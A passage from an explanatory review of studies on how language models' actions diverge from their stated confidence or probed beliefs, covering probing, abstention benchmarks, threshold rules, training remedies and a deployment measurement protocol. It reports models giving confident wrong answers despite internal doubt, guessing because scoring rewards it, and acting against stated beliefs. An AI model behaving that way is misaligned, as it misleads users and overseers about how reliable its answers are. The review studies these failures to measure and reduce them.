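where g_a is the score of the state that move a leads to, and the sum covers all four moves. The fitting procedure looks for scores that make the observed moves as likely as possible.

Given the beliefs and values, the regret from each move has two parts. The belief-action gap is the value lost compared with the best single move under the estimated belief. The value of knowing the state is the additional value the agent could gain if it knew exactly where it was.

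Suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the agent is in cell X and a 40% chance that it is in cell Y. Moving left is worth 1 in X and 0 in Y, while moving up is worth 0 in X and 1 in Y. The agent moves up, which has an expected value of 0.4. Moving left has an expected value of 0.6, so the belief-action gap is 0.2. An agent that knew its cell would always get 1, so the value of knowing the state is 0.4, and the total regret is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

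The averages over all moves were:

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. But the belief-action gap can also shrink when the probes get worse. If the probes in the example had given each cell a 50% chance, both moves would have had an expected value of 0.5. The gap would have fallen to zero and the value of knowing the state would have risen to 0.5, even though the agent made the same move.

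The probes were less accurate after reasoning. On states they had not seen in training, they identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. On those states, the belief-action gap fell by 0.117 and the value of knowing the state rose by 0.088, so total regret hardly changed. The model probably had not lost track of the grid, which was printed in its prompt. When the researchers asked it directly about walls next to the agent in 15 states, it was right every time, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction.

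The estimated values are an even weaker part of the analysis. On held-out states, the value model correctly predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Random guessing among four moves would get 25%, and because the moves were unevenly distributed, always guessing the most common one might have done better than 29.2%.

If the inferred values are wrong, the method can record a belief-action gap even when the agent acts on its real preferences. Some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may reflect a value model that fitted the later moves better. The raw numbers are also not on exactly the same scale, because each condition had its own fitted value model.

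A control experiment gives better evidence that the model had useful information it did not act on. In a separate four-room grid, a value model predicted 45.4% of the agent's own moves. When the researchers trained it on the best moves instead, using the same internal activity, it predicted 96.0% of them. The activity therefore contained enough information to find good moves. But the value model learned which moves were good from its training labels, so the result does not show that the language model had worked them out.

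### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's choice during its reasoning. They interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced the model to choose a move at each one, and recorded the probability of each option. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed.

Across 1,276 decisions, the model committed to a move a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning. Before committing, it switched its preferred move six times on average. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the 753 decisions where its text also settled on a move, its preference nearly always settled before the text did, by a median of 523 tokens.

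The model rarely corrected its stated beliefs when its preferred move changed. At points during the reasoning, the researchers asked the model six questions about the current state, such as whether a neighbouring cell was a wall. At least one answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move. All six answers stayed correct in 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a best move to a worse one.

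The questions covered facts about the grid, not the route, so this may not be a failure to use correct beliefs. A person planning a journey with a map can change their route several times without changing any belief about where the roads are. Similarly, the model may have had the correct facts but lacked a correct plan. The clearest contradictions were three decisions in which the model said that a direction was blocked and still moved that way. However, these three cases were picked from failures, so they cannot show how common this is, and the model reported the blocked directions in separate replies from its moves.

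The written reasoning strongly affected the choice. When the researchers combined the prompt for one decision with reasoning from another, the model gave the move associated with the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the original move 0.13 to 0.17. They also tried adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second-favourite move. The model switched to that move every time if the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.70, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95.

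Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. A probe could read from that activity how decided the model was, but steering it towards a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in 20.8%. These edits may have targeted the wrong place, but the results show that changing a readable signal does not necessarily change the action.

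For tool use, by contrast, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes could predict which tasks six models would fail without a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, before the models had written anything. Cheng and colleagues found that probes could also predict whether a model was about to call a tool, and that steering could reverse the decision. These results fit the idea that models detect the need for a tool but fail to act on it. However, the probes may have learned to recognise difficult kinds of problem, such as arithmetic with large numbers, rather than any estimate the models had formed of their own ability.

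### Beliefs about an opponent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares the information probes can recover from models with the models' statements and actions. In its simplest game, the model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent who chooses each letter with a fixed but hidden probability. The prompt gives the payoffs and all previous moves. The study used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and also included poker and a game about finding a hidden player.

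Probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of five hidden quantities, including the opponent's strategy. The researchers then calculated how much each model would have earned if it had always made the best response to the belief recovered from the probes. This strategy earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the two-choice games. Always making the best response to the model's stated belief would also have earned more than its own play.

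The 95% figure overstates the failure because it counts even tiny shortfalls. A model that plays the better move with probability 0.99 still earns slightly less than a strategy that always plays it. Average payoff is more informative. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. Acting on the recovered belief would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over its actual play.

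Even this large loss does not show that the model had an accurate belief and ignored it, for two reasons. First, the opponent's strategy is easy to estimate by counting previous moves. A simple predictor using only the prompt estimated it nearly as well as the internal probe, so the probe may have been picking up the move history more than any conclusion the model had drawn from it.

Second, many of the games required no belief about the opponent. The payoffs were independent random numbers from 0 to 10, so in half of such games, on average, one move pays more whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to compare payoffs, regardless of what it believes about the opponent.

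A bias towards the letter A explains some of the poor play. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a lower and widely varying probability when it was labelled B. Changing the order of the options showed that the preference followed the letter, not the position.

They also tested whether changing the model's beliefs would change its moves. Steering the model towards a different belief about its opponent's strategy shifted its choices in the expected direction in about 70% of games, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the recovered belief into the prompt changed its choices much more, but did not consistently raise its payoffs. If the only problem were that the belief did not influence the choice, stating it in the prompt should have raised payoffs. The models seem to have had trouble working out the best move even when the prompt stated the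 belief.

The researchers argue that the model should be able to use the information easily, because later parts of the network start by computing the same kind of weighted sum as a probe. This shows that the model could use the information with suitable weights, but not that training produced those weights.

In harder games, the knowledge was often missing. When two types of opponent differed only in how often they chose each move, the larger models' probes identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when the opponent's strategy also depended on the type of round. It was sometimes close to random guessing when identifying the opponent required working out the best strategies from payoff tables.

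The main tests required a single-letter reply with no written reasoning, which gave the models little opportunity to calculate expected payoffs. The gap largely closed for the newer GPT-5.4 mini in two-choice games but reopened in three-choice games. This pattern fits a limit on calculation better than a general failure to act on beliefs.

### Training that rewards answering

Rewards in training may also lead a model to answer when it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing by scoring "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer.

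Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first declines to guess and scores 60. The second guesses every time and scores 68 on average, with 32 wrong answers. If developers choose models by this score, they will choose the second. If the score subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 60 and the second would average 36.

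Kalai and colleagues also explain where the wrong answers come from. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a large body of text, but no pattern lets it infer an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. They show that errors should occur even if the training text contains none. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in that text, a pretrained model should be expected to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but scoring that rewards guessing discourages this.

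The results for pretraining are mathematical, but the claim about later training is an argument from incentives and needs evidence that such training changes behaviour. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some, from tests of 20 models on over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, because they lacked necessary details, rested on false premises or had no known answer.

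Two of the models were ordinary chat models with extra training in reasoning. That training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. These models often gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning, which is close to what the explanation predicts. Allowing longer reasoning generally made the models worse at abstaining.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared successive training stages of one model, Tülu 3. The final stage, which rewarded correct answers on tasks a program could check, reduced abstention. Overall, though, training after pretraining improved abstention on most kinds of question, with little benefit for questions that lacked necessary context. The explanation is therefore more convincing as a claim about rewarding correct answers than as a claim about all training after pretraining.

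The benchmark has two weaknesses as a test of the gap between belief and action. It didn't compare abstention with a stated probability, so it can't rule out that a model answered because it overlooked the missing information and was confident. The replies were also judged by another model, whose verdicts matched human labels on only 88% of a sample. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) addresses the first weakness more directly. It reports that reasoning models internally distinguish unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on them.

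*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a newer study, suggests that the habit persists. Models expressed uncertainty in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. These hedges distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). When models answered questions that lacked necessary context, they mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption in just 27 of 471 answers. The models were not asked for probabilities, so some may not have known that they were guessing.

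A habit of answering would explain why the RiskEval models answered at almost the same rate when the penalty for a mistake rose to 100, but not why GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions in another study, or why some models kept asking for more information about cancer patients. A prompt can evidently override the habit, and Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention with a carefully written system prompt. The habit also doesn't explain bets on the wrong side of a market or needless calls to a calculator. Reinforcement learning with different rewards is the most direct way to test how much of the gap comes from training.

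### Choosing at random

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers. The researchers told the models to select each server with equal probability, so that an attacker watching the patrol could not exploit a pattern. Each model made 1,024 separate choices.

If the patrol follows the instruction, an attacker succeeds 75% of the time whichever server they choose. If the patrol doesn't follow it, the attacker can choose the server inspected least. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of its choices and server B in nearly all the others, so the best attack against it would succeed 99.9% of the time. The best attack would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

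The prompt gave the models the correct probabilities, so their failure was in producing choices that matched them. Models failed in a similar way when Gu and colleagues asked them for random digits, decimals and draws from a bell curve. They favoured numbers such as 7 and 42, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, did not solve the problem.

Supplying a random number often helped. For example, Gu and colleagues gave a model the number 0.639 and asked it to choose one of seven colours. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7 to get 4.47, rounded down to 4 and counted from zero to reach the fifth colour. Given such a number, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters made choices that were statistically indistinguishable from an even distribution. They needed at least 8 billion parameters to turn the number into a draw from a bell curve.

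This supports the prediction that models can carry out a random policy once they have a source of randomness. Later training may be part of the cause. When asked for a random digit without reasoning, Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit, while the version without later training put no more than 14% on any digit.

Most tests of the action-belief gap don't require randomness. A model with a confidence of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.80 should always abstain, and the Kelly formula gives a single best stake. The opponents in the two-choice games also followed fixed strategies, so one move was normally best. An inability to choose at random can explain poor play against an adaptive opponent, but not the failures in betting, search and abstention.

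It could still distort sampling confidence. A model asked for a random digit might correctly state that each has a 10% chance, yet return the same one in two thirds of its replies. Its sampling confidence in that digit would then be about 0.67.

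## Can prompting, training or an outside rule close the gap?

A developer who finds that a model's actions do not fit its stated confidence can reword the prompt, train the model further, or have software make the decision using an outside rule. Only the outside rule takes the decision away from the model. To apply it, the software needs just the model's answer and its stated confidence.

### Telling the model to use its confidence

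The easiest remedy to try is an extra instruction. Pal and colleagues tested three in their challenge test, in which a user says an answer is wrong and the model either keeps or changes it. They added each instruction separately to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) of the three open models they studied. The table shows the average change in consistency, on the scale from −1 to +1.

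| Added instruction | Change, sampling confidence | Change, logit confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the others | +0.120 | +0.056 |
| End the reply with a confidence from 0% to 100% | +0.192 | +0.009 |
| Answer briefly, without step-by-step reasoning | +0.097 | +0.019 |

Asking for a percentage helped most when confidence was measured by sampling, and hardly at all when it was measured from logits. About two thirds of the sampling gain came from one dataset, GPQA, where Llama's score rose by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.85. Without GPQA, the average gain was 0.08. All three instructions raised Gemma's GPQA score by 0.81 to 0.86, although one only asked for brief answers. Such similar gains suggest something odd about the original run more than a benefit from any particular instruction.

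A score can rise because the model defends different answers, or because the new prompt changes which answers it seems confident about. Pal and colleagues speculate that prompts guide long replies more easily than single-token probabilities. If so, some of the improvement may have come from a change in measured confidence rather than in the model's behavior.

RiskEval's basic prompt already asked for a numerical confidence. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low. Abstention rates, regret and policy consistency hardly changed.

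The order of events may explain why a similar request worked better in one test than in the other. In the challenge test, the model writes its percentage before the user objects, so a figure such as 55% is already in its context when it keeps or changes its answer. RiskEval prompts models for an answer followed by a confidence, so a model that writes them in that order has committed to its answer before it writes the number. Aggarwal's market experiment fits this explanation, since models answered far less often when told to judge first whether the outcome could be known. But reasoning models can estimate their confidence before they answer, and Wang and colleagues report no exception for the ones they tested.

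The two tests also set different standards. A model scores higher in the challenge test if it gives way somewhat more often on the answers it doubts. To do well in RiskEval, it must convert the penalty into a confidence threshold and abstain when its confidence is below that threshold. An instruction could therefore improve a model's score in the challenge test while the model still answers almost every question in RiskEval. Nobody has tried the same instruction on the same models in both tests.

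### Letting software apply the threshold

An outside rule avoids this difficulty. The model supplies an answer and a confidence c, and a program releases the answer only if c is at least L/(1 + L). This rule would produce the scores given earlier for RiskEval models that followed their stated confidence. On HLE, the hardest benchmark, it would have raised GPT-5-mini's normalised score at high penalties from −0.537 to −0.087. Averaged over all penalties, the rule improved the score in 29 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GPT-5-nano on GSM8K, where it was underconfident.

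Every decision now fits the stated confidence, so policy consistency is 100% whatever the model would have chosen. The result depends instead on which answers get through. If the program releases a share s of the answers, and a fraction a of those are right, the normalised score is

s × (a − L/(1 + L)).

At a penalty of 10, releasing 20% of the answers with 50% accuracy gives a score of 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.909), or about −0.08, so a modest number of confident mistakes is enough to produce a score like GPT-5-mini's.

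Withholding every answer would have done even better than the rule on HLE. On GPQA Diamond, it would have given GPT-5-mini nearly all of the rule's gain at high penalties. So at high penalties, the rule helped mainly by withholding answers, and differences in stated confidence between questions added little.

The threshold rule maximises the expected score when confidence is well calibrated, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out formally. Calibration has to hold in deployment as well as on a benchmark. Suppose answers at 0.90 confidence were right 90% of the time in testing, and L = 4. Each one scored 0.90 − 0.10 × 4 = 0.50 points on average. If users ask harder questions and only 60% of those answers are right, each one loses 1.00 point on average, but the program keeps releasing them because their confidence is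 still 0.90.

An outside rule also discards any information that the model's own choice adds. It would have lowered the score of the agent described earlier that stated 0.60 confidence on 500 tasks but chose well which ones to keep. A rule also cannot supply an answer the model declined to give, so it would not have helped the models in the cancer-care study that asked for more information when they should have chosen a treatment.

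### Interrupting a model that has noticed a problem

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* combines an outside monitor with a prompt. The 2025 study gave five open reasoning models unanswerable maths problems, such as ones missing a necessary quantity. It prompted them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked enough information.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 16.9% of the unanswerable problems in the SUM test set. On 27.8%, it invented the missing information and answered. Its most common failure, on the other 55.3%, was to keep reasoning until it reached the token limit.

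To see whether the models had noticed the flaw, the researchers interrupted failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model correctly abstained at one of these interruptions. It could often also explain why the problem was unanswerable, though the request for an explanation revealed that it was. Probes trained on the models' internal activity also distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems, usually with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

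The remedy uses such a probe while the model works:

1. Split the reasoning into segments, for example wherever the model writes "wait".
2. After each segment, have the probe estimate the probability that the problem is unanswerable.
3. If the estimate exceeds a set level, insert a warning that the problem may lack information and an order to reply "I don't know" if it does.
4. End the reasoning early where further steps are unnecessary.

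The researchers tested this on SUM and on a second set of maths problems, UMWP.

| Model | SUM: abstained on unanswerable | SUM: correct on answerable | UMWP: abstained on unanswerable | UMWP: correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 30.7% → 54.7% | 77.7% → 77.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 47.7% → 77.3% | 90.3% → 90.0% |
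| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 49.7% → 60.3% | 90.0% → 89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 80.0% → 87.3% | 94.3% → 93.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 82.3% → 92.7% | 94.3% → 92.5% |

Abstention rose in every case, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. The models' explanations also improved. On SUM, R1-Distill-Llama-8B correctly explained the flaw in 53% of the unanswerable problems, up from 14%. The probe's training problems came from SUM, so the gains on UMWP show some transfer, but only to other maths questions.

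Part of the improvement may come from new information, because the inserted text mentions signs of a flaw detected by a probe trained on labelled examples. A variant that intervened only when the model's own interim answer was "I don't know" is a better test of whether the model has knowledge it doesn't use. On SUM, this variant raised abstention to 53.1% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 41.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both gains are substantial, but the probe raised the Qwen model's abstention much further, to 73.9%.

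### Training on the results of actions

Training can reward good decisions directly. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit task, in which a player has 50 turns to press coloured buttons. Each button gives random rewards that vary around its own hidden average, so the player must divide its turns between trying new buttons and pressing the best one found so far.

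A standard strategy, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, gives each button a value equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often. An untried button has an infinite value, so a player following the algorithm tries every button once.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write out the algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but even then it chose that button only 21% of the time. It much more often chose the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper gives both 58% and 64% for this). In one example, it worked out that the untried buttons had infinite value, but put them off and pressed the green one, whose value was 1.47.

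The 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 both performed better after reinforcement learning on rewards from the game. In a ten-button game, the smaller model tried about 40% of the buttons before training and 12 percentage points more afterwards. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons increased exploration further.

Schmied and colleagues write in their abstract that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they measured that gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, before any training. They did not compare the smaller models' calculations with their choices before and after training. A model that pressed more new buttons after training may have begun to act on its calculations, or it may only have picked up a habit of trying new things.

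The study gives little evidence of transfer either, because Schmied and colleagues tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on. The tasks included recommending films and playing noughts and crosses, where training raised the smallest model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75 (a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1).

The most effective change to exploration was a rule that made the model try every button once. With it, Gemma 2 27B nearly matched the UCB algorithm, because the model could already choose well among buttons it had tried.

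### Rewarding accurate confidence

Other training methods aim to improve the stated confidence. RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model for reporting an accurate confidence as well as for answering correctly. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, point out that such methods often need an external rule to turn the stated confidence into a decision. The methods improve what the model states, but its actions improve only if something else makes them follow the stated confidence. They can also reduce accuracy, as in the search-agent experiment described earlier, where a squared-error reward halved the number of correct answers.

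Training for accurate confidence is nevertheless closely related to training for good decisions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for stated confidence by averaging the rewards for answering or abstaining over many thresholds. For example, suppose that at threshold t a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one costs t, and abstaining earns nothing. A program releases the answer whenever the stated confidence c is at least t. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model earns

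- c − c²/2 if the answer is right
- −c²/2 if the answer is wrong.

If a model states confidence c and its true probability of being right is q, its expected reward is qc − c²/2. This is highest when c = q, so the model does best by stating its true probability. A program can then apply an outside rule with whatever threshold a user needs.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains confidence for use with a cutoff, but puts more weight on ranking. It estimates the cutoff from a set of questions and the error rate a user will tolerate, then rewards the model for placing right answers above the cutoff and wrong ones below it. Confidence trained this way could be useful even if answers given a confidence of 0.80 were not right 80% of the time.

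*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) directly trains a model's decision to answer or abstain. It has the model answer a question several times and bases the reward for abstaining on how much the answers agree. This ties the decision to sampling confidence, so, like that measure, it can fail when the model repeats the same mistake.

### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

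He et al. trained a model to adjust its behaviour to a confidence target p given in the prompt. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −p/(1 − p), which is −9 for a target of 0.90. With this penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above p.

An earlier attempt with the same rewards failed because the model gave wrong answers at about the same rate whatever the target. He et al. trace this to the training algorithm, which has the model attempt each question several times, subtracts the average reward for those attempts from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards.

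Suppose a model answers wrongly in four of eight attempts and abstains in the other four. The penalty for each wrong answer is 1 at a target of 0.50 and 9 at a target of 0.90. After the division, wrong answers count as −1 and abstentions as +1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards, and most groups had only one or two different rewards.

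He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation. In the example, the adjusted rewards become ±0.5 at a target of 0.50 and ±4.5 at 0.90. Very large penalties could then dominate training, so they multiplied the rewards for each target p by (1 − p)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. Because this scales every outcome for a given target equally, answering is still worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds p.

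The resulting model, built on Qwen3-4B, responded to the target. As p rose from 0.10 to 0.90, its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the earlier method or a fixed penalty barely changed.

The model still answered too often at the top of the range. With a penalty of 9, an answer that is right 81% of the time loses about 0.9 points on average. The model lost about 0.5 points per question at the 0.90 target. It would have lost about 1.8 if it had behaved as it did at the lowest target, and nothing if it had abstained on every question. The lower targets were also easy to meet, since answers with 68% accuracy satisfy any target up to 0.60 without the model adjusting its behaviour.

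This is the best evidence of transfer among these training studies. The training questions came from a maths dataset and from HotpotQA, while the eight benchmarks also covered science and short factual questions. But every question stood alone and had a numerical target in the prompt. He and colleagues did not test whether the model would become more cautious when a mistake could delete a file or lose a customer's money. Their main result shows that the model abstains more when the target rises, but not that it abstains on the questions where its stated confidence falls below the target.

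## How should the gap be measured before a deployment relies on stated confidence?

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, someone has to check that it works in the finished system, and the right check depends on how the system uses the confidence. For example, a company might want an agent to decide customers' refund requests and pass the doubtful ones to staff. If a wrong decision costs four times as much as a right one saves, the agent should decide alone only when its confidence is at least 0.80. The company could have software read the stated confidence and apply that threshold, or it could rely on the agent to ask for help on its own. Or it might still be choosing a model and have only a published calibration score to judge by.

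### Three uses of confidence

If software applies the threshold, the company needs to know how often decisions above 0.80 are right on live requests. That accuracy can be poor even when the overall ECE is low. Suppose the agent states 0.60 on 900 of 1,000 requests and gets 60% of them right, then states 0.95 on the other 100 and gets 70% right. Its ECE is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, which looks excellent. But the software releases only the 100 confident decisions, and they lose an average of 0.50 points each (0.70 − 0.30 × 4).

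Well-calibrated confidence can also leave the software with no answers to release. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three measures of confidence on factual and mathematical questions, using Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The results below cover the 842 questions with all three measures, and the models answered about 28% of them correctly.

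| Measure | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The middle columns come from a standard way of splitting the Brier score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each confidence bin differs from overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and here it is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20.

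Verbal confidence had half the expected calibration error of sampling agreement but also half the resolution. Its error was low because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never exceeded 0.50 after calibration, so a threshold of 0.80 would have withheld every answer in those nine.

The company can measure discrimination by withholding the least confident decisions first, as it would when escalating them, and plotting the accuracy of the rest as more are withheld. Wang and colleagues report the average height of this curve, which equals overall accuracy if confidence carries no information. On HLE, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.533, well above its implied accuracy of about 0.39. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.049, slightly below its implied accuracy of 0.07, so withholding its least confident answers would not have helped.

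If the company trusts the agent to decide when to ask for help, it should first measure how often the agent decides alone and is wrong, and how often it sends staff a request it would have decided correctly. Neither measurement requires a stated confidence, but stated confidence helps explain the errors. If the agent wrongly decides 40 requests alone, and its stated confidence was above 0.80 on 30 of them, those 30 errors came from overconfidence. The other ten came from acting despite doubt. An external rule that sent staff every request with a stated confidence of 0.80 or lower would have prevented those ten errors but not the other 30.

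A published calibration score is useful to the company only if it predicts one of these results. Pal and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between calibration and consistency, which is a reason not to assume that it does, though they tested only seven models. Cacioli found a similar mismatch between accuracy and the tendency to withdraw wrong answers more often than right ones. Among the tested models other than DeepSeek R1, GLM-5 ranked first on accuracy but ninth on withdrawal, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth on accuracy but second on withdrawal.

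The company would do better to test each of the three candidate models on the company's own requests. Checking whether published scores rank the models correctly would not be enough, because a random ranking would be right one time in six.

### A measurement protocol

The following protocol covers all three uses:

1. Collect several hundred real requests whose correct outcomes staff can establish, including difficult ones.
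2. Run the agent with its real instructions, tools and history. Save a copy of its context just before each decision.
3. In the copy, ask how likely the agent's decision is to be right. Let the original run continue without this question.
4. Ask about the same request in isolation, without the tools or history.
5. Repeat the confidence questions and the decision at least five times each.
6. Repeat the test with different penalties for mistakes and with changes to the surrounding text.
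7. Calculate the measures described below, with intervals.
8. Run the same requests again after any change to the model, instructions or tools.

The copy matters because asking a model for its confidence can change what it does next. Pal and colleagues found that asking for a percentage made models more consistent when challenged. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven small models on 524 trivia questions and found that asking for one of ten confidence categories pushed accuracy below 5% in six of them. A developer who collected confidence that way would be testing a system that behaves differently from the one people use. If the product will ask for confidence in the same conversation, the developer should also test that version and compare its decisions with those of the version that doesn't ask.

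The copy is harder to time for models that reason before acting. In the grid-world experiment, the model's choice settled about halfway through its reasoning, so confidence measured before the reasoning may reflect a belief that the model later revised. The best time to make the copy is after the reasoning and before the decision. When a provider hides the reasoning, the company may have to let the model reason again in each copy, which adds noise.

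Asking for the agent's confidence both in isolation and in a copy of the saved context separates a change of belief from a failure to act on it. Suppose the agent decides 150 of 200 requests alone. In isolation, its confidence reaches 0.80 on only 90 requests, so at least 60 of its decisions appear to contradict its confidence. In the saved context, its confidence reaches 0.80 on 140 requests, so at least 10 decisions appear to contradict it. Most of the apparent gap came from the history, which raised the agent's confidence before it acted. The company can judge whether that increase was justified by checking which set of confidences is better calibrated to the outcomes.

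Changing the penalty tests the decision separately from the belief. Penalties of 1, 4 and 19 put the threshold at 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. As the penalty rises, the agent should state about the same confidence but ask for help more often. In half the runs, the company can state the threshold instead of the penalty. If the agent responds only to the stated threshold, it has trouble working out the threshold from the penalty, and adding a line to the instructions that states the threshold may fix this.

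The changes to the surrounding text should include some that are relevant to the decision and some that aren't. A receipt showing that the customer bought the item too long ago should change both the agent's stated confidence and its decision, while an impatient tone should change neither. If an irrelevant change makes the agent decide alone more often but leaves its stated confidence the same, the change is affecting the decision through something other than stated confidence.

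The company should also try different wordings of the confidence question. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels, and for a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that larger models state steadier confidences across different wordings, so this inconsistency may be smaller in current leading models. Rewording can also show that a fault doesn't depend on how the question is worded. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average verbal confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy across prompt variants, and all five models remained overconfident when the question used a different scale.

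Those averages excluded prompt variants that too rarely produced a readable confidence, but a live system has to handle every request, including those where the agent doesn't state one. If the agent gives no number on 10% of requests, the company needs a rule for those cases and should count them in its results.

In Ghosh and colleagues' study, models chose between answering a question and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and passing earned nothing, so answering was the better choice only when the chance of being right was above 0.67. The models stated a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 on 13,121 of 15,000 questions, yet passed on 26.8% of those. This may be an action-belief gap, but models that give nearly every answer 90 or more could also be stating a number out of habit, with little connection to any estimate that could guide their choice. Repeating each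 question would show whether noise explains the result. Deciding between the other two explanations requires evidence that stated confidence is informative, such as an ability to predict which answers are right.

### How much disagreement comes from noise?

Noise alone can make a model seem to contradict itself, as near-ties could have done in the betting test. To see how often, suppose a model has an underlying belief of 0.55 and a decision threshold of 0.50. It makes one estimate when it states its confidence and another when it decides. Each estimate is 0.55 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10.

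An estimate falls below 0.50 if its error is below −0.05, or half a standard deviation under the average. This has a probability of 0.31, which leaves 0.69 for an estimate above 0.50. The two estimates fall on opposite sides with a probability of

2 × 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.43.

So on cases like this one, 43% of the model's decisions would conflict with its stated confidence even though there was no real gap. The chance falls quickly as the belief moves away from the threshold:

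| Underlying belief | Chance that two estimates fall on opposite sides of 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 43% |
| 0.60 | 27% |
| 0.70 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 0.3% |

If the beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would be 2 × 0.10/√π, or about 11%. A workload with many borderline cases would have a higher average.

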